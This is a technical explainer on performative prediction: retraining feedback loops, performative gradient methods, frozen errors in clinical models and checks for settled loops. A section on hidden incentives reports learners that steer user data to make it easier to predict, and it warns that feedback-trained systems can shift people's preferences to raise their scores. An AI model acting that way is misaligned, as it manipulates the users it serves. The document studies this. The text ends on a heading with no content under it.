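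Another of their experiments addresses retraining. They trained one model only on data from users who got exploration and another only on data from users who didn't, then ran both in the same system without exploration. The model trained on the exploration data was less uncertain, and its advantage in user satisfaction kept growing for three months. This gain must have come from the better data rather than from exploration during the test.

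*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later system at Pinterest that increased views of fresh content by 350%. Pinterest compared users who could see only older content with users who also saw new content, after randomly removing items to keep the two catalogues the same size. The long-term gain in user retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration.

Pinterest also changed its models so that they needed less exploration. The models had learned to rely on an item's past engagement, which made them underrate new items. The engineers now hide engagement figures at random during training, so the models have to use the content itself. Because Pinterest introduced these changes alongside more exploration, the 350% figure doesn't measure the effect of exploration alone.

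Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against splitting the catalogue, partly because users do worse with fewer items to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured this effect in a test that drastically reduced the number of creators whose posts users could see. Brief views of exploration content fell by 1.2%, but completed views fell by 19.0%, and users partly switched to established content. A split test can therefore make exploration look less appealing than it would be across the full catalogue.

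Exploration can also strengthen a loop that the organisation wants to weaken. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) examines a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo attributes this to the campaign revealing high demand for the content it promoted, which the recommender then learned to show more often. The broader data improved the system's predictions of what people would watch, but this worked against the company's aim.

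### The costs of randomising

Randomising gives some people worse service so that the model can learn. On a video platform, this may mean a few dull recommendations. A random police patrol is more intrusive because it exposes residents to police attention that the prediction did not justify.

Random draws also treat similar people differently. Under the school's mixture, two students with identical records may get different help purely by chance. Such differences tend to even out when decisions recur often, as with recommendations, but not for a student who faces the decision only once. Drawing one model for the whole school each year would treat classmates alike, but students in different years could still get different help.

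Small probabilities make reweighted data very noisy. Suppose an officer would find a crime on 10% of patrols in an area, and the department estimates this rate from 1,000 days of weighted records. If the officer patrols the area on half the days, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the officer patrols it on 1% of days, the standard error is 10 points, as large as the rate itself, and the department would need about 50 times as many days of records to match the precision of the first estimate.

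A minimum probability for every area limits this noise, but it leaves fewer patrols to assign using predictions. With ten areas, a minimum of 5% each commits half of all patrols in advance. With 100 areas, the minimum can't exceed 1%, even if the department ignores its predictions.

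## Modelling the data's response before updating

The damping methods so far fit each new model to existing data, without predicting how deploying the model will change the data. A team that can estimate this change can include it in the update and aim for the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. This can stabilise a runaway loop without the bias that a penalty introduces, but it also allows training to lower the loss by making people easier to predict.

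### The missing term in the gradient

Because θ affects both the predictions and the data, the gradient of the performative risk has two terms:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)].

Both averages are over data from D(θ), and p_θ(z) is the probability density of the data point z under the model θ.

Repeated gradient descent uses only the first term, which can be computed from the loss and data collected under the current model. The second term weights each data point's loss by how much more or less common such points would become if θ changed slightly. Data from a single deployment don't contain this information, so the team has to compare several deployments or assume a model of the response.

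In the simple loop with half the squared loss, let the gap be the average outcome minus the prediction, 1 + bθ − θ. The first term is minus the gap. Raising θ by one unit also raises the average outcome by b, so the second term is b times the gap. The team doesn't know b exactly and has to use an estimate b̂, which gives the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(1 − b̂)(1 + bθₜ − θₜ).

The error multiplier is 1 − η(1 − b̂)(1 − b). The table shows the runaway loop, where b = 1.5, with a step size of η = 1.

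| Estimate b̂ | Error multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | Settles at −2; error falls tenfold in about 8 rounds |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | Settles at −2; error falls tenfold in about 22 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | Never moves |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | Diverges |

The estimate b̂ can be quite inaccurate, but it has to be on the same side of 1 as b, because the sign of 1 − b̂ determines the direction of the update. When b is above 1, raising a prediction that is too low raises the outcome by even more, so only lowering the prediction closes the gap.

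The same mistake can make the slow loop diverge when full retraining would have converged. The earlier comparison of 40,000 visitors put b between 0.7 and 1.1. With b̂ = 1.1 and a step of 1, the multiplier is 1.01, so the loop diverges. Even with the correct estimate of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.99, so the error shrinks about ten times more slowly than under full retraining. The overshooting loop needs a step below 0.125.

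Accuracy is also all that this method offers. In the runaway loop, the prediction of −2 comes true but still badly undervalues the video.

A wrong estimate of the response doesn't move the fixed point in the simple loop, because the gap is zero there, but it does in other loops. Suppose a retailer sells 10 − θ units at a price of θ, so revenue peaks at 25 when the price is 5. Gradient steps that ignore the response raise the price as long as anyone buys, and end at 10 with no sales. The full gradient, which includes the response, leads to 5 if the retailer knows that sales fall by one for each unit increase in price. If the retailer believes that sales fall by only half as much, the price settles at about 6.7 and revenue at about 22.

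### Estimating the response from recent deployments

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, turn the two-term gradient into an algorithm called performative gradient descent:

1. Make the first H updates with ordinary gradient steps. Record each model and a summary of the data it produced, such as their average.
2. Deploy the current model, collect data, and calculate the new summary and the first term of the gradient.
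3. Regress the changes in the summary on the changes in the model over the last H deployments. The slopes estimate how the data respond.
4. Calculate the second term from these slopes and the assumed shape of the distribution.
5. Take a step using both terms and return to step 2.

The method assumes that the team knows the shape of the distribution, for instance normal with a fixed spread, and that the model affects only the summary. H must be at least the number of parameters. Outside drift distorts the slopes, just as it distorts an estimate of b from successive models.

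The step size is a compromise, because long steps can make the slope between two models differ from the slope at the current one, while short steps turn small errors in the summaries into large errors in the slope. For one parameter and a convex performative risk, Izzo and colleagues prove that the gradient falls to the order of δ^(1/5), where δ is the largest error in a summary. Halving this limit requires summaries that are 32 times as accurate, which takes about 1,000 times as much data per deployment.

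The experiments used simulated data. In one, where spammers altered their emails to get past a filter, performative gradient descent reached a loss about 9% lower than ordinary gradient steps did, while full retraining alternated between two much worse models. In a linear regression where the ordinary methods settled far from the optimum, performative gradient descent reduced the loss more than tenfold.

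These results assume that the population responds at once. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extend the method to slower responses. Each round's summary now depends on the deployed model and on the previous summary, so the regression estimates two slopes. In one dimension, the long-run response is

(slope for the model) / (1 − slope for the previous summary).

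For example, suppose a quarter of the population responds per round in the runaway loop. The slopes are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for the model and 0.75 for the previous summary, so the long-run response is 0.375/0.25 = 1.5, the true b. A team that overlooked the slow response would use 0.375, which is below 1 although the true value is above it. Even with the right estimate, the loop settles only with steps below two thirds, because the data lag behind the model.

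In one simulation, the previous state took 64 rounds to fade by 99%, yet the method came close to the optimum within 50 deployments. In a spam simulation, it needed six deployments. The regression needs at least twice as many past deployments as there are parameters, which rules out large models unless people respond to something simpler. For example, applicants usually react to their credit score rather than to thousands of weights, so the team can estimate the response to the score alone.

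### Fitting the response first

A team can also learn the response in a separate experiment and then optimise offline. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, do this for linear shifts, where each data point is z₀ + Mθ. Here z₀ is what the data point would have been under a model with all parameters at zero, and the matrix M describes the response. Their method has two stages:

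1. Deploy n randomly drawn models, collect one data point from each, and estimate M by linear regression. Then deploy the zero model and collect n more data points.
2. For each candidate θ, add the estimated shift M̂θ to the data from the zero model, and choose the candidate with the lowest average loss on its own simulated data.

The two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ data points to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, where d is the number of parameters and the data have a similar number of dimensions. Derivative-free methods, which perturb the model at random and observe only how its loss changes, need about d²/Δ². Making Δ ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as much data with the two-stage method and 100 times as much with derivative-free methods.

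Derivative-free methods also need a convex performative risk, because otherwise they may stop at a poor local minimum. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for full retraining, provided that blending two models never produces worse data than using each of them part of the time. In some loops, the risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is. In the simple loop, its curvature is (1 − b)², which is never negative, and this is why the two-term gradient can handle the runaway loop.

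Miller and colleagues tested the methods on the credit simulator used in earlier papers. With weak feedback, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand data points, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With very strong feedback (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning. The test favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond linearly, as the method assumes. A real bank using it would also have to make thousands of decisions with random models.

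A model can have low risk and still be far from the optimum. In the slow loop, an error of 0.05 in b moves the calculated optimum from 10 minutes to either 6.7 or 20. A prediction of 20 leads to an average outcome of 19. That one-minute error adds only 0.5 to a loss of about 50 from ordinary variation between visitors. These predictions are therefore hard to tell apart by their loss on the data, although they would rank the video very differently.

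Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to learn the response from existing logs by treating the old prediction as an extra input when predicting the outcome. This works if the logged predictions were partly random or took only a few distinct values. It can fail if the prediction was a smooth function of the other inputs. Suppose the slow loop has settled for many videos, so that each one's prediction is exactly ten times its merit. Then "merit plus 0.9 times the prediction" and "ten times merit, with no feedback" fit the logs equally well.

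### When the response model is wrong

Real populations rarely follow a simple formula, so Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when the team fits a response model from a family that doesn't contain the true response. As in the two-stage method, the team deploys varied models, fits the response model, and minimises the performative risk it implies.

Let E be the largest difference, over all candidate models, between the true performative risk and the one calculated from the fitted response. The chosen model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most 2E:

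1. The chosen model's true risk is at most E above its calculated risk.
2. Its calculated risk is no higher than the optimum's calculated risk, because the team chose the model with the lowest calculated risk.
3. The optimum's calculated risk is at most E above its true risk.

E comes from sampling error and from using the wrong family of models. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n for many response models, but collecting more data does not remove the error from using the wrong family.

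Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin. When the prediction is θ, the coin shows 1 with probability 0.5 + μθ + cθ², but the team models that probability as 0.5 + kθ. If the team tries predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, k approaches μ + 0.75c. The table uses μ = 0.1 and unlimited data.

| True response | Stable point | Plug-in choice | Performative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | Predicts 0.595, loss 0.241 | Predicts 0.635, loss 0.240 | Predicts 0.634, loss 0.240 |
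| c = 0.2 | Predicts 0.65, loss 0.228 | Predicts 0.75, loss 0.219 | Predicts 1, loss 0.200 |

The straight-line fit does almost no harm when the response curves slightly, but it misses the optimum by a wide margin when the curve is stronger. Even then, it achieves a lower loss than the stable point.

The guarantee can be weak. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and 5% of the population behaves in ways the response model doesn't describe, the bound allows an excess risk of 0.2 even with unlimited data. A badly chosen family can also rule out the right answer. One of Lin and Zrnic's examples assumes that a share of outcomes equals the prediction. This share can't exceed 1, so in the runaway loop the estimate of b would never rise above 1, however much data was collected.

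*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) adds confidence intervals to the plug-in method and extends it to several organisations whose models affect one another's data, such as competing banks. Its estimator supplements scarce outcomes with machine predictions and corrects for the predictions' errors. Under the paper's conditions, no regular estimator has a smaller error in large samples. But the intervals are for the optimum under the best-fitting response model. In the coin example with c = 0.2, they would narrow around 0.75, although the true optimum is 1.

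### Searching without a response model

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much the team knows about the distribution map. They note that a team able to simulate the response can train a near-optimal model without any real deployments. At the other extreme, a team may know only an upper limit on how strongly the data respond.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search that Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) designed for this case. After deploying each model θₜ, the team can calculate the loss of any other model θ′ on the observed data. Deploying θ′ would shift the data, but this can change its loss by at most Lε‖θ′ − θₜ‖, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The search uses these limits to discard every candidate that must be worse than one already found, then deploys one of the rest.

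In the simple loop, how much one deployment reveals depends on the known limit on the size of b. Suppose the loss is the absolute error, there is no noise, and the team deploys a prediction of 0. The outcome is 1, so the loss is 1. In the slow loop, a team that knows b is at most 0.9 in size can discard every prediction below 0 or above 20, because each would have a higher loss. A prediction of 30, for example, is 29 away from the observed outcome, and deploying it could move the outcome by at most 27, so its loss would be at least 2. In the runaway loop, where the limit is 1.5, the first deployment rules out nothing.

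The search doesn't need a convex performative risk and avoids the error that a wrong response model introduces, but it improves slowly. Lin and Zrnic give its excess risk as roughly n^(−1/(d+1)) after n samples. With ten parameters (d = 10), halving this risk takes about 2,000 times as much data, whereas halving the plug-in method's sampling error takes only four times as much. An imperfect response model is therefore the more realistic option for most teams.

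### Learning and steering

The main objection to all these methods is to their goal. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that when the data describe people, minimising the performative risk means inducing those people to behave in ways that are easy to classify, which may not be good for them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the distinction exact by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model currently deployed:

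PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on current data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the effect of steering, the change in loss caused by the new model moving the data.

In the coin example with c = 0.2, replacing the stable model with the optimum lowers the loss from 0.228 to 0.200. But on the stable model's data, the new prediction of 1 has a loss of 0.351, so it describes current conditions less well than the stable model does. The whole improvement comes from steering, which raises the share of ones from 65% to 80%. A team can make this calculation after any deployment by comparing the new model's loss on old and new data, though some of the difference may come from drift the model didn't cause.

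How much an organisation can gain from steering depends on its performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as the largest average change it could cause in participants' data with a given set of actions. Under regularity conditions, the gap between a model fitted to current data and the performative optimum is at most a constant times this power. An organisation with no performative power can improve only by learning. In a simple economic model, outside options reduce a firm's performative power, personalised predictions increase it, and competition between two platforms with interchangeable services removes it.

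Steering can also burden people in ways that the loss doesn't measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among a broad class of assumptions about how people respond to a classifier, assuming that everyone responds rationally leads to the optimum that places the greatest burden on qualified people. This burden is the effort they have to spend on changing their features to get the decision they deserve.

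### Steering that nobody programmed

A training process can reward steering even if nobody adds the second gradient term. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. It calls an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve performance but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to that incentive, as is the case with ordinary gradient steps.

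In two small tests, a learner fails if it gives up performance now to improve the conditions it will face later. In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds about 0.25 to the squared error, but removes the randomness of the other in the next round. In the second, an agent can gain half a point now but lose a full point in the next round. The agent is trained to maximise only its reward in the current round, so it should always take the half point.

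Learners almost always passed the test under ordinary training. Adding population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often led to failure, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same. Failure was especially common with many learners and frequent selection. Learners that had improved their own future conditions scored well, so they were copied.

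This failure can also occur without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs without any population, though only from a specially chosen starting point. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so the action that improved the next round tended to coincide with good conditions, and the algorithm attributed those conditions to that action.

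Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user type increased its interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Some drift is unavoidable in the simulation, so the evidence for the incentive is the extra drift under population-based training at equal accuracy. This extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

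A team that keeps whichever model version had the best accuracy last month is selecting on results that the versions helped to produce. It could therefore favour versions that make users more predictable, even if each version is trained as though it had no effect on the data.

The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that changes its environment leaves the benefit to the next one. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The exception was small populations with selection after every step, where the agent still gave up the immediate half point up to 20% of the time.

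In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the copies had become too different for the same behaviour to suit all of them. Swapping also needs several similar groups of users who don't influence one another, which are hard to find on real platforms. Removing the incentive to cause drift doesn't prevent drift that happens as a side effect.

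### Including people's welfare in the objective

Steering can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes its own prediction false because the driver brakes. To distinguish good steering from bad, Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on undesirable data to the loss. A bank, for example, could penalise high default rates. In the loops where they prove that the performative risk is convex, adding any convex penalty of this kind keeps it convex.

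Full retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so such a penalty is the same for every candidate model and does not affect which one fits best. The penalty can influence the update only if the method accounts for how the data respond to the model.

In the runaway loop, suppose the platform wants to keep watch time near 1, the amount the video would get on its own merits, so it adds half the squared distance from 1 to the loss. The optimal prediction moves from −2 to −0.2, and watch time rises from −2 to 0.7. The platform thus accepts a prediction error of 0.9 minutes to keep the video visible.

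The penalty also means that the platform needs a better estimate of b. Without it, any b̂ above 1 leads to the same fixed point if the step is small enough. But when the penalty is included, an estimate of 1.2 instead of 1.5 makes the loop settle at about −0.11, where watch time is 0.84. The team would unknowingly get a different balance between accuracy and watch time from the one it chose.

Someone also has to decide what counts as good for people and how much accuracy to give up for it. The bank can at least record its default rate. For a news feed, the obvious measures of welfare are clicks, ratings and surveys, and the recommender can influence all of them. Krueger and colleagues warn that training on human feedback has the same weakness, because a system can improve its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. A welfare term therefore needs a measure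 that the model can't easily improve without helping people, such as whether a borrower is still solvent years later.

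## Checking whether a settled loop has frozen in an error

When a retraining loop settles, new versions stop changing and no other model fits the latest data better. Both are true of every stable point by definition, so neither is evidence that the model is right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model with a lower loss may still exist, because the team has compared alternatives only on data the current model produced. A low loss doesn't rule out an error either, since the slow loop's inflated prediction of 10 minutes matches the average watch time exactly.

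### The worst model can be stable

Miller and colleagues prove that a stable point can have the highest performative risk of any model. In their example, deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

The best fit to these data is (εβ/γ)θ. If ε is below γ/β, full retraining therefore converges to the stable point at 0 from any start. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

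PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

When ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and 0 is the worst model. Between the two thresholds, retraining reliably converges to this worst model. For example, with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.9 and models limited to between −10 and 10, the loss is 0 at the stable point and −40 at either limit.

With β = γ = 1, this loss equals half the squared error minus z²/2, so it suits an organisation that wants both accurate predictions and outcomes far from zero. Retraining ignores the z²/2 term because it depends only on the data, so the models follow the same path as under squared error, for which 0 is the best model. Nobody could tell from the sequence of versions whether the loop had found the best model or the worst.

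### How the loop magnifies a labelling error

Suppose every recorded outcome is too high by a constant e, perhaps because the video player keeps counting for a few seconds after a visitor leaves. Full retraining becomes

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + e + bθₜ.

The first round adds e to the prediction. The higher prediction then changes the next outcome by be, which changes the one after that by b²e, and so on. The total is

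e(1 + b + b² + …) = e/(1 − b).

The sum converges only if b is between −1 and 1, but the difference between the fixed points with and without the error is e/(1 − b) for any b other than 1. The error grows tenfold in the slow loop. Once small steps have settled the overshooting loop, only a quarter of the error remains, because drivers' reactions cancel the rest.

A pull of weight λ toward a correct reference changes the settled error to e/(1 + λ − b). With λ = 1, the error is about 0.9e in the slow loop and 2e in the runaway loop. Any error in the reference adds to these amounts.

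An audit of the labels can understate the problem. With e = 0.1, the slow loop settles at 11 minutes instead of 10, and the actual watch time is 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 minutes. Timing the visits by hand would reveal a discrepancy of only 0.1 minutes, although the faulty labels have raised the prediction by a full minute. After the labels are corrected, the excess still takes about seven rounds to halve.

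### Clinical models that make themselves look accurate

In medicine, a frozen error can cause deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with a good outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

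Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without. The new policy withholds treatment from the patients with fast-growing tumours, which lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. If the hospital retrains, the new model correctly predicts 20% survival for untreated fast-growing tumours, and the policy seems even better justified.

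A falling AUC can equally be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
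| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so any change in AUC comes from that group's outcomes. The table is meant to help judge past deployments, not to replace a trial.

They also prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if using it did not change any treatment that affects the outcome. (With a calibrated model, for example, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome.) Retraining fits the model to the new outcomes, which restores calibration and removes this sign that the model has changed them.

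*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save many such patients, the hospital would never learn this from its own data.

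### Models that degrade because they help

A successful model can also spoil its training data. Suppose patients with certain signs have a 30% risk of death without treatment, and a drug prevents two thirds of these deaths. Doctors give the drug to a share of patients equal to twice the predicted risk. With a prediction of 30%, 60% of patients get the drug and 18% die. If the model is retrained on the outcomes, its prediction settles at about 21%. Then 43% of patients get the drug and 21% die, which matches the prediction, so the model looks accurate even though more patients die than before.

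Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 using 130,000 intensive care admissions from two American health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that after one retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. According to HealthDay (2023), no updating method maintained performance in every setting.

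A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model to predict kidney injury, and two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The interventions were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected.

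Later work has mostly refined the diagnosis and compared remedies. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, but these need either good trial data or the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The problem has also arisen in a deployed system. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a risk score used in Scotland and notes that family doctors could already see and act on the previous version's scores.

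### Groups that disappear or do worse

A settled loop can be accurate on average because it has driven away the people it served badly. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that retraining can eliminate a group. In an example from the 2024 version, the right prediction is 1 for 70% of users and 0 for the rest. The model makes one prediction for everyone, and each round the group with the larger loss shrinks by a tenth of the difference in losses.

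If each model fits the current users, the first prediction is 0.7 and the average squared error is 0.21. The larger group's margin above 50% then grows by a fifth each round, and the smaller group is gone by the sixth round. The prediction settles at 1, with zero error.

In the paper's second example, the groups keep their sizes, but members of the larger group can more easily raise their scores to pass a cutoff. Retraining raises the cutoff to 0.625. The model is then right about everyone in the larger group and 88% of the smaller one, so overall accuracy is 96%. Its only mistakes are rejecting nearly a quarter of the qualified members of the smaller group.

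Jin and colleagues warn that common fairness methods can stop a loop from settling. One penalises differences between the groups' losses, which can make the objective non-convex and remove the guarantee of convergence. Another trains on the least favourable mix of groups, and in their example its prediction alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. However, the example uses the mix that was worst for the previous model. Minimising the worst-case loss, as the method requires, gives a prediction of 0 in the first round, and the loop stays there.

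Three proposed alternatives are to penalise each group's squared average loss, to penalise each person's squared loss, or to give more weight to groups that had a high loss in the previous round. All three still converge if feedback is weak enough, but a stronger fairness term requires weaker feedback. In a simulation on credit data, the penalty on individual losses clearly reduced the gap between age groups but somewhat increased overall loss, while the other two methods barely changed the gap.

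Their guarantees don't cover the example of the disappearing group, which has more than one stable point. Even if the model minimised only the group penalty, the smaller group would still disappear, but in the thirteenth round instead of the sixth.

### Outcomes pushed to extremes

Minimising the performative risk directly can create errors that ordinary retraining would avoid. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study a prediction θ of the probability p that something happens. The average squared error is

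(θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, so a developer who can influence p may gain from a wrong prediction, as in the biased-coin example.

One of their examples is a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients if the published cure rate θ had no effect, and the actual rate is 0.4θ + 0.6 × 0.6. Ordinary retraining settles at 60%, which is accurate. Minimizing performative risk instead means announcing 80%, which raises the actual rate to 68%. For a drug that would cure 40%, it means announcing 20%, which lowers the actual rate to 32%. If the weight on θ were at least 0.5 instead of 0.4, minimizing performative risk would mean announcing 100% for the first drug and 0% for the second.

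With self-negating feedback, ordinary retraining shifts outcomes further than minimising the performative risk does. These results assume a yes-or-no outcome and a linear response, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### First check: outcomes the model could not affect

The team should first compare its predictions with outcomes from a hold-out group that it didn't use for training, because this measures the frozen error directly. The loop passes if the two agree within sampling error. The slow loop fails because it predicts 10 minutes and the hold-out group averages 1. With 10,000 held-out visitors, the standard error is 0.1 minutes, so a much smaller discrepancy would also be visible. If the platform needs only a ranking, it should compare the order of the videos instead.

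A forecast that is supposed to come true, such as the delay on a road, should fail this check.

The check can't detect a labelling error that affects both groups. In the slow loop with e = 0.1, it reveals the gap between 11 and 1.1, but not that the 1.1 should be 1. Finding that error requires checking some labels by hand. The check also shows nothing about treatments that the held-out patients don't get. If doctors refuse ECMO to transplant patients even without seeing the model's score, the held-out transplant patients die too, and a predicted survival of 0% passes the check.

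### Second check: a restart from a different model

Next, the team can start a second loop from a very different model, on a group of users who have little contact with the rest, and check whether it settles in the same place as the first. If it doesn't, the result depends on the loop's history. If the quantity being estimated doesn't depend on the model, at least one of the loops has also settled on a wrong value.

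In the ECMO example, suppose the treatment has improved and would now save 25% of transplant patients. If the loop starts from a prediction of 0%, it stays there. If it starts from 20%, patients receive ECMO, 25% of them survive, and the prediction settles at 25%. The bounded runaway loop also fails, since it gets stuck at 10 or −10 depending on where it starts.

Passing the restart test is much weaker evidence than failing it. When feedback is weak enough for the basic convergence theorem to apply, every restart leads to the same stable point, even if that point is wrong. Restarts also agree when every loop uses the same faulty labels or the same wrong reference. A new model doesn't bring back users who have left, so the second loop has to start with a mix of users similar to the one the first loop started with.

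A loop can wrongly fail the test if the team stops too early. Two copies of the slow loop that start at 0 and 20 are still 9.6 apart after seven rounds, so the team should check whether the distance keeps shrinking.

Noise also causes false alarms. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) shows that the usual standard error for a single round can understate the uncertainty even near the stable point, because it leaves out errors carried over from earlier rounds. In the slow loop with 10,000 visitors per round, a team comparing two settled copies would wrongly find a significant difference about 39% of the time if it used the single-round standard error of 0.1, compared with 5% if it used the full 0.23.

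### Third check: less damping on a small slice

The team can then weaken the damping for a subset of users and see whether the model moves away from where it settled. This test needs a separate model for those users, retrained only on their data. Otherwise, data from everyone else would keep the new model close to the old one.

Full retraining on the slice, without damping, is the best way to find a loop that has stopped before reaching its fixed point. For example, if steps of 1/k have nearly frozen the slow loop at 5.3, one round of full retraining moves it to about 5.8, and further rounds take it toward 10. If the model stays where it is, the loop passes, because damping isn't holding it there.

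With a penalty, the movement also provides an estimate of the uninfluenced outcome. Let a be that outcome and let the reference be 0. The settled prediction is then a/(1 + λ − b), so

1/θ = (1 − b)/a + λ/a.

In the runaway loop, the prediction settles at 2 with λ = 1 and at 2.5 with λ = 0.9. The value of 1/θ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when λ falls by 0.1, so a = 1 and b = 1.5. Because both loops run at the same time, outside drift that affects both distorts this estimate less than it distorts estimates from successive versions. But the estimate is sensitive to noise. If the team measured 2.6 instead of 2.5, it would calculate a = 0.87.

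The changes must be small because this loop's prediction rises steeply as λ falls toward 0.5. The team should set a limit in advance and restore the old penalty if the slice's predictions reach it.

If the prediction moves when λ changes, the new value may be worse than the old one. In the slow loop, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 moves the prediction from 0.91 to 1.67, further from the uninfluenced value of 1. A prediction that doesn't move passes the check but can still be wrong. For example, a model pulled toward an already inflated reference of 10 stays at 10 however weak the pull becomes.

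### Fourth check: outcomes for each group

Finally, for as long as the loop runs, the team should record how many people remain in each group, how accurate the predictions for them are, and what happens to them. The loop passes if no group shrinks or does worse than a comparable group without the model. It fails if, for instance, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%, even if the AUC has risen.

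The count of people the model is meant to serve must come from outside the model's own data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers stop using the product, so later training data contain only native speakers, and the measured error no longer includes the people the assistant failed. The company could detect this by comparing its users with everyone who bought the device, or with census figures.

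A change in a group's outcomes may have causes other than the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks several situations by how hard it is to tell whether a clinical model has deteriorated. It is easiest when only flagged patients receive a new treatment, and hardest when unflagged patients also start to get treatment, perhaps because the standard of care has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

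Tracking outcomes by group can't reveal harm to a group that nobody thought to define. If the hospital recorded survival only by age and sex, the loss among patients with fast-growing tumours would be spread across every category. Tracking also can't reveal harm that began before the records did, because a group that has done badly since the records began shows no decline.

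## Assistants retrained on their users' feedback

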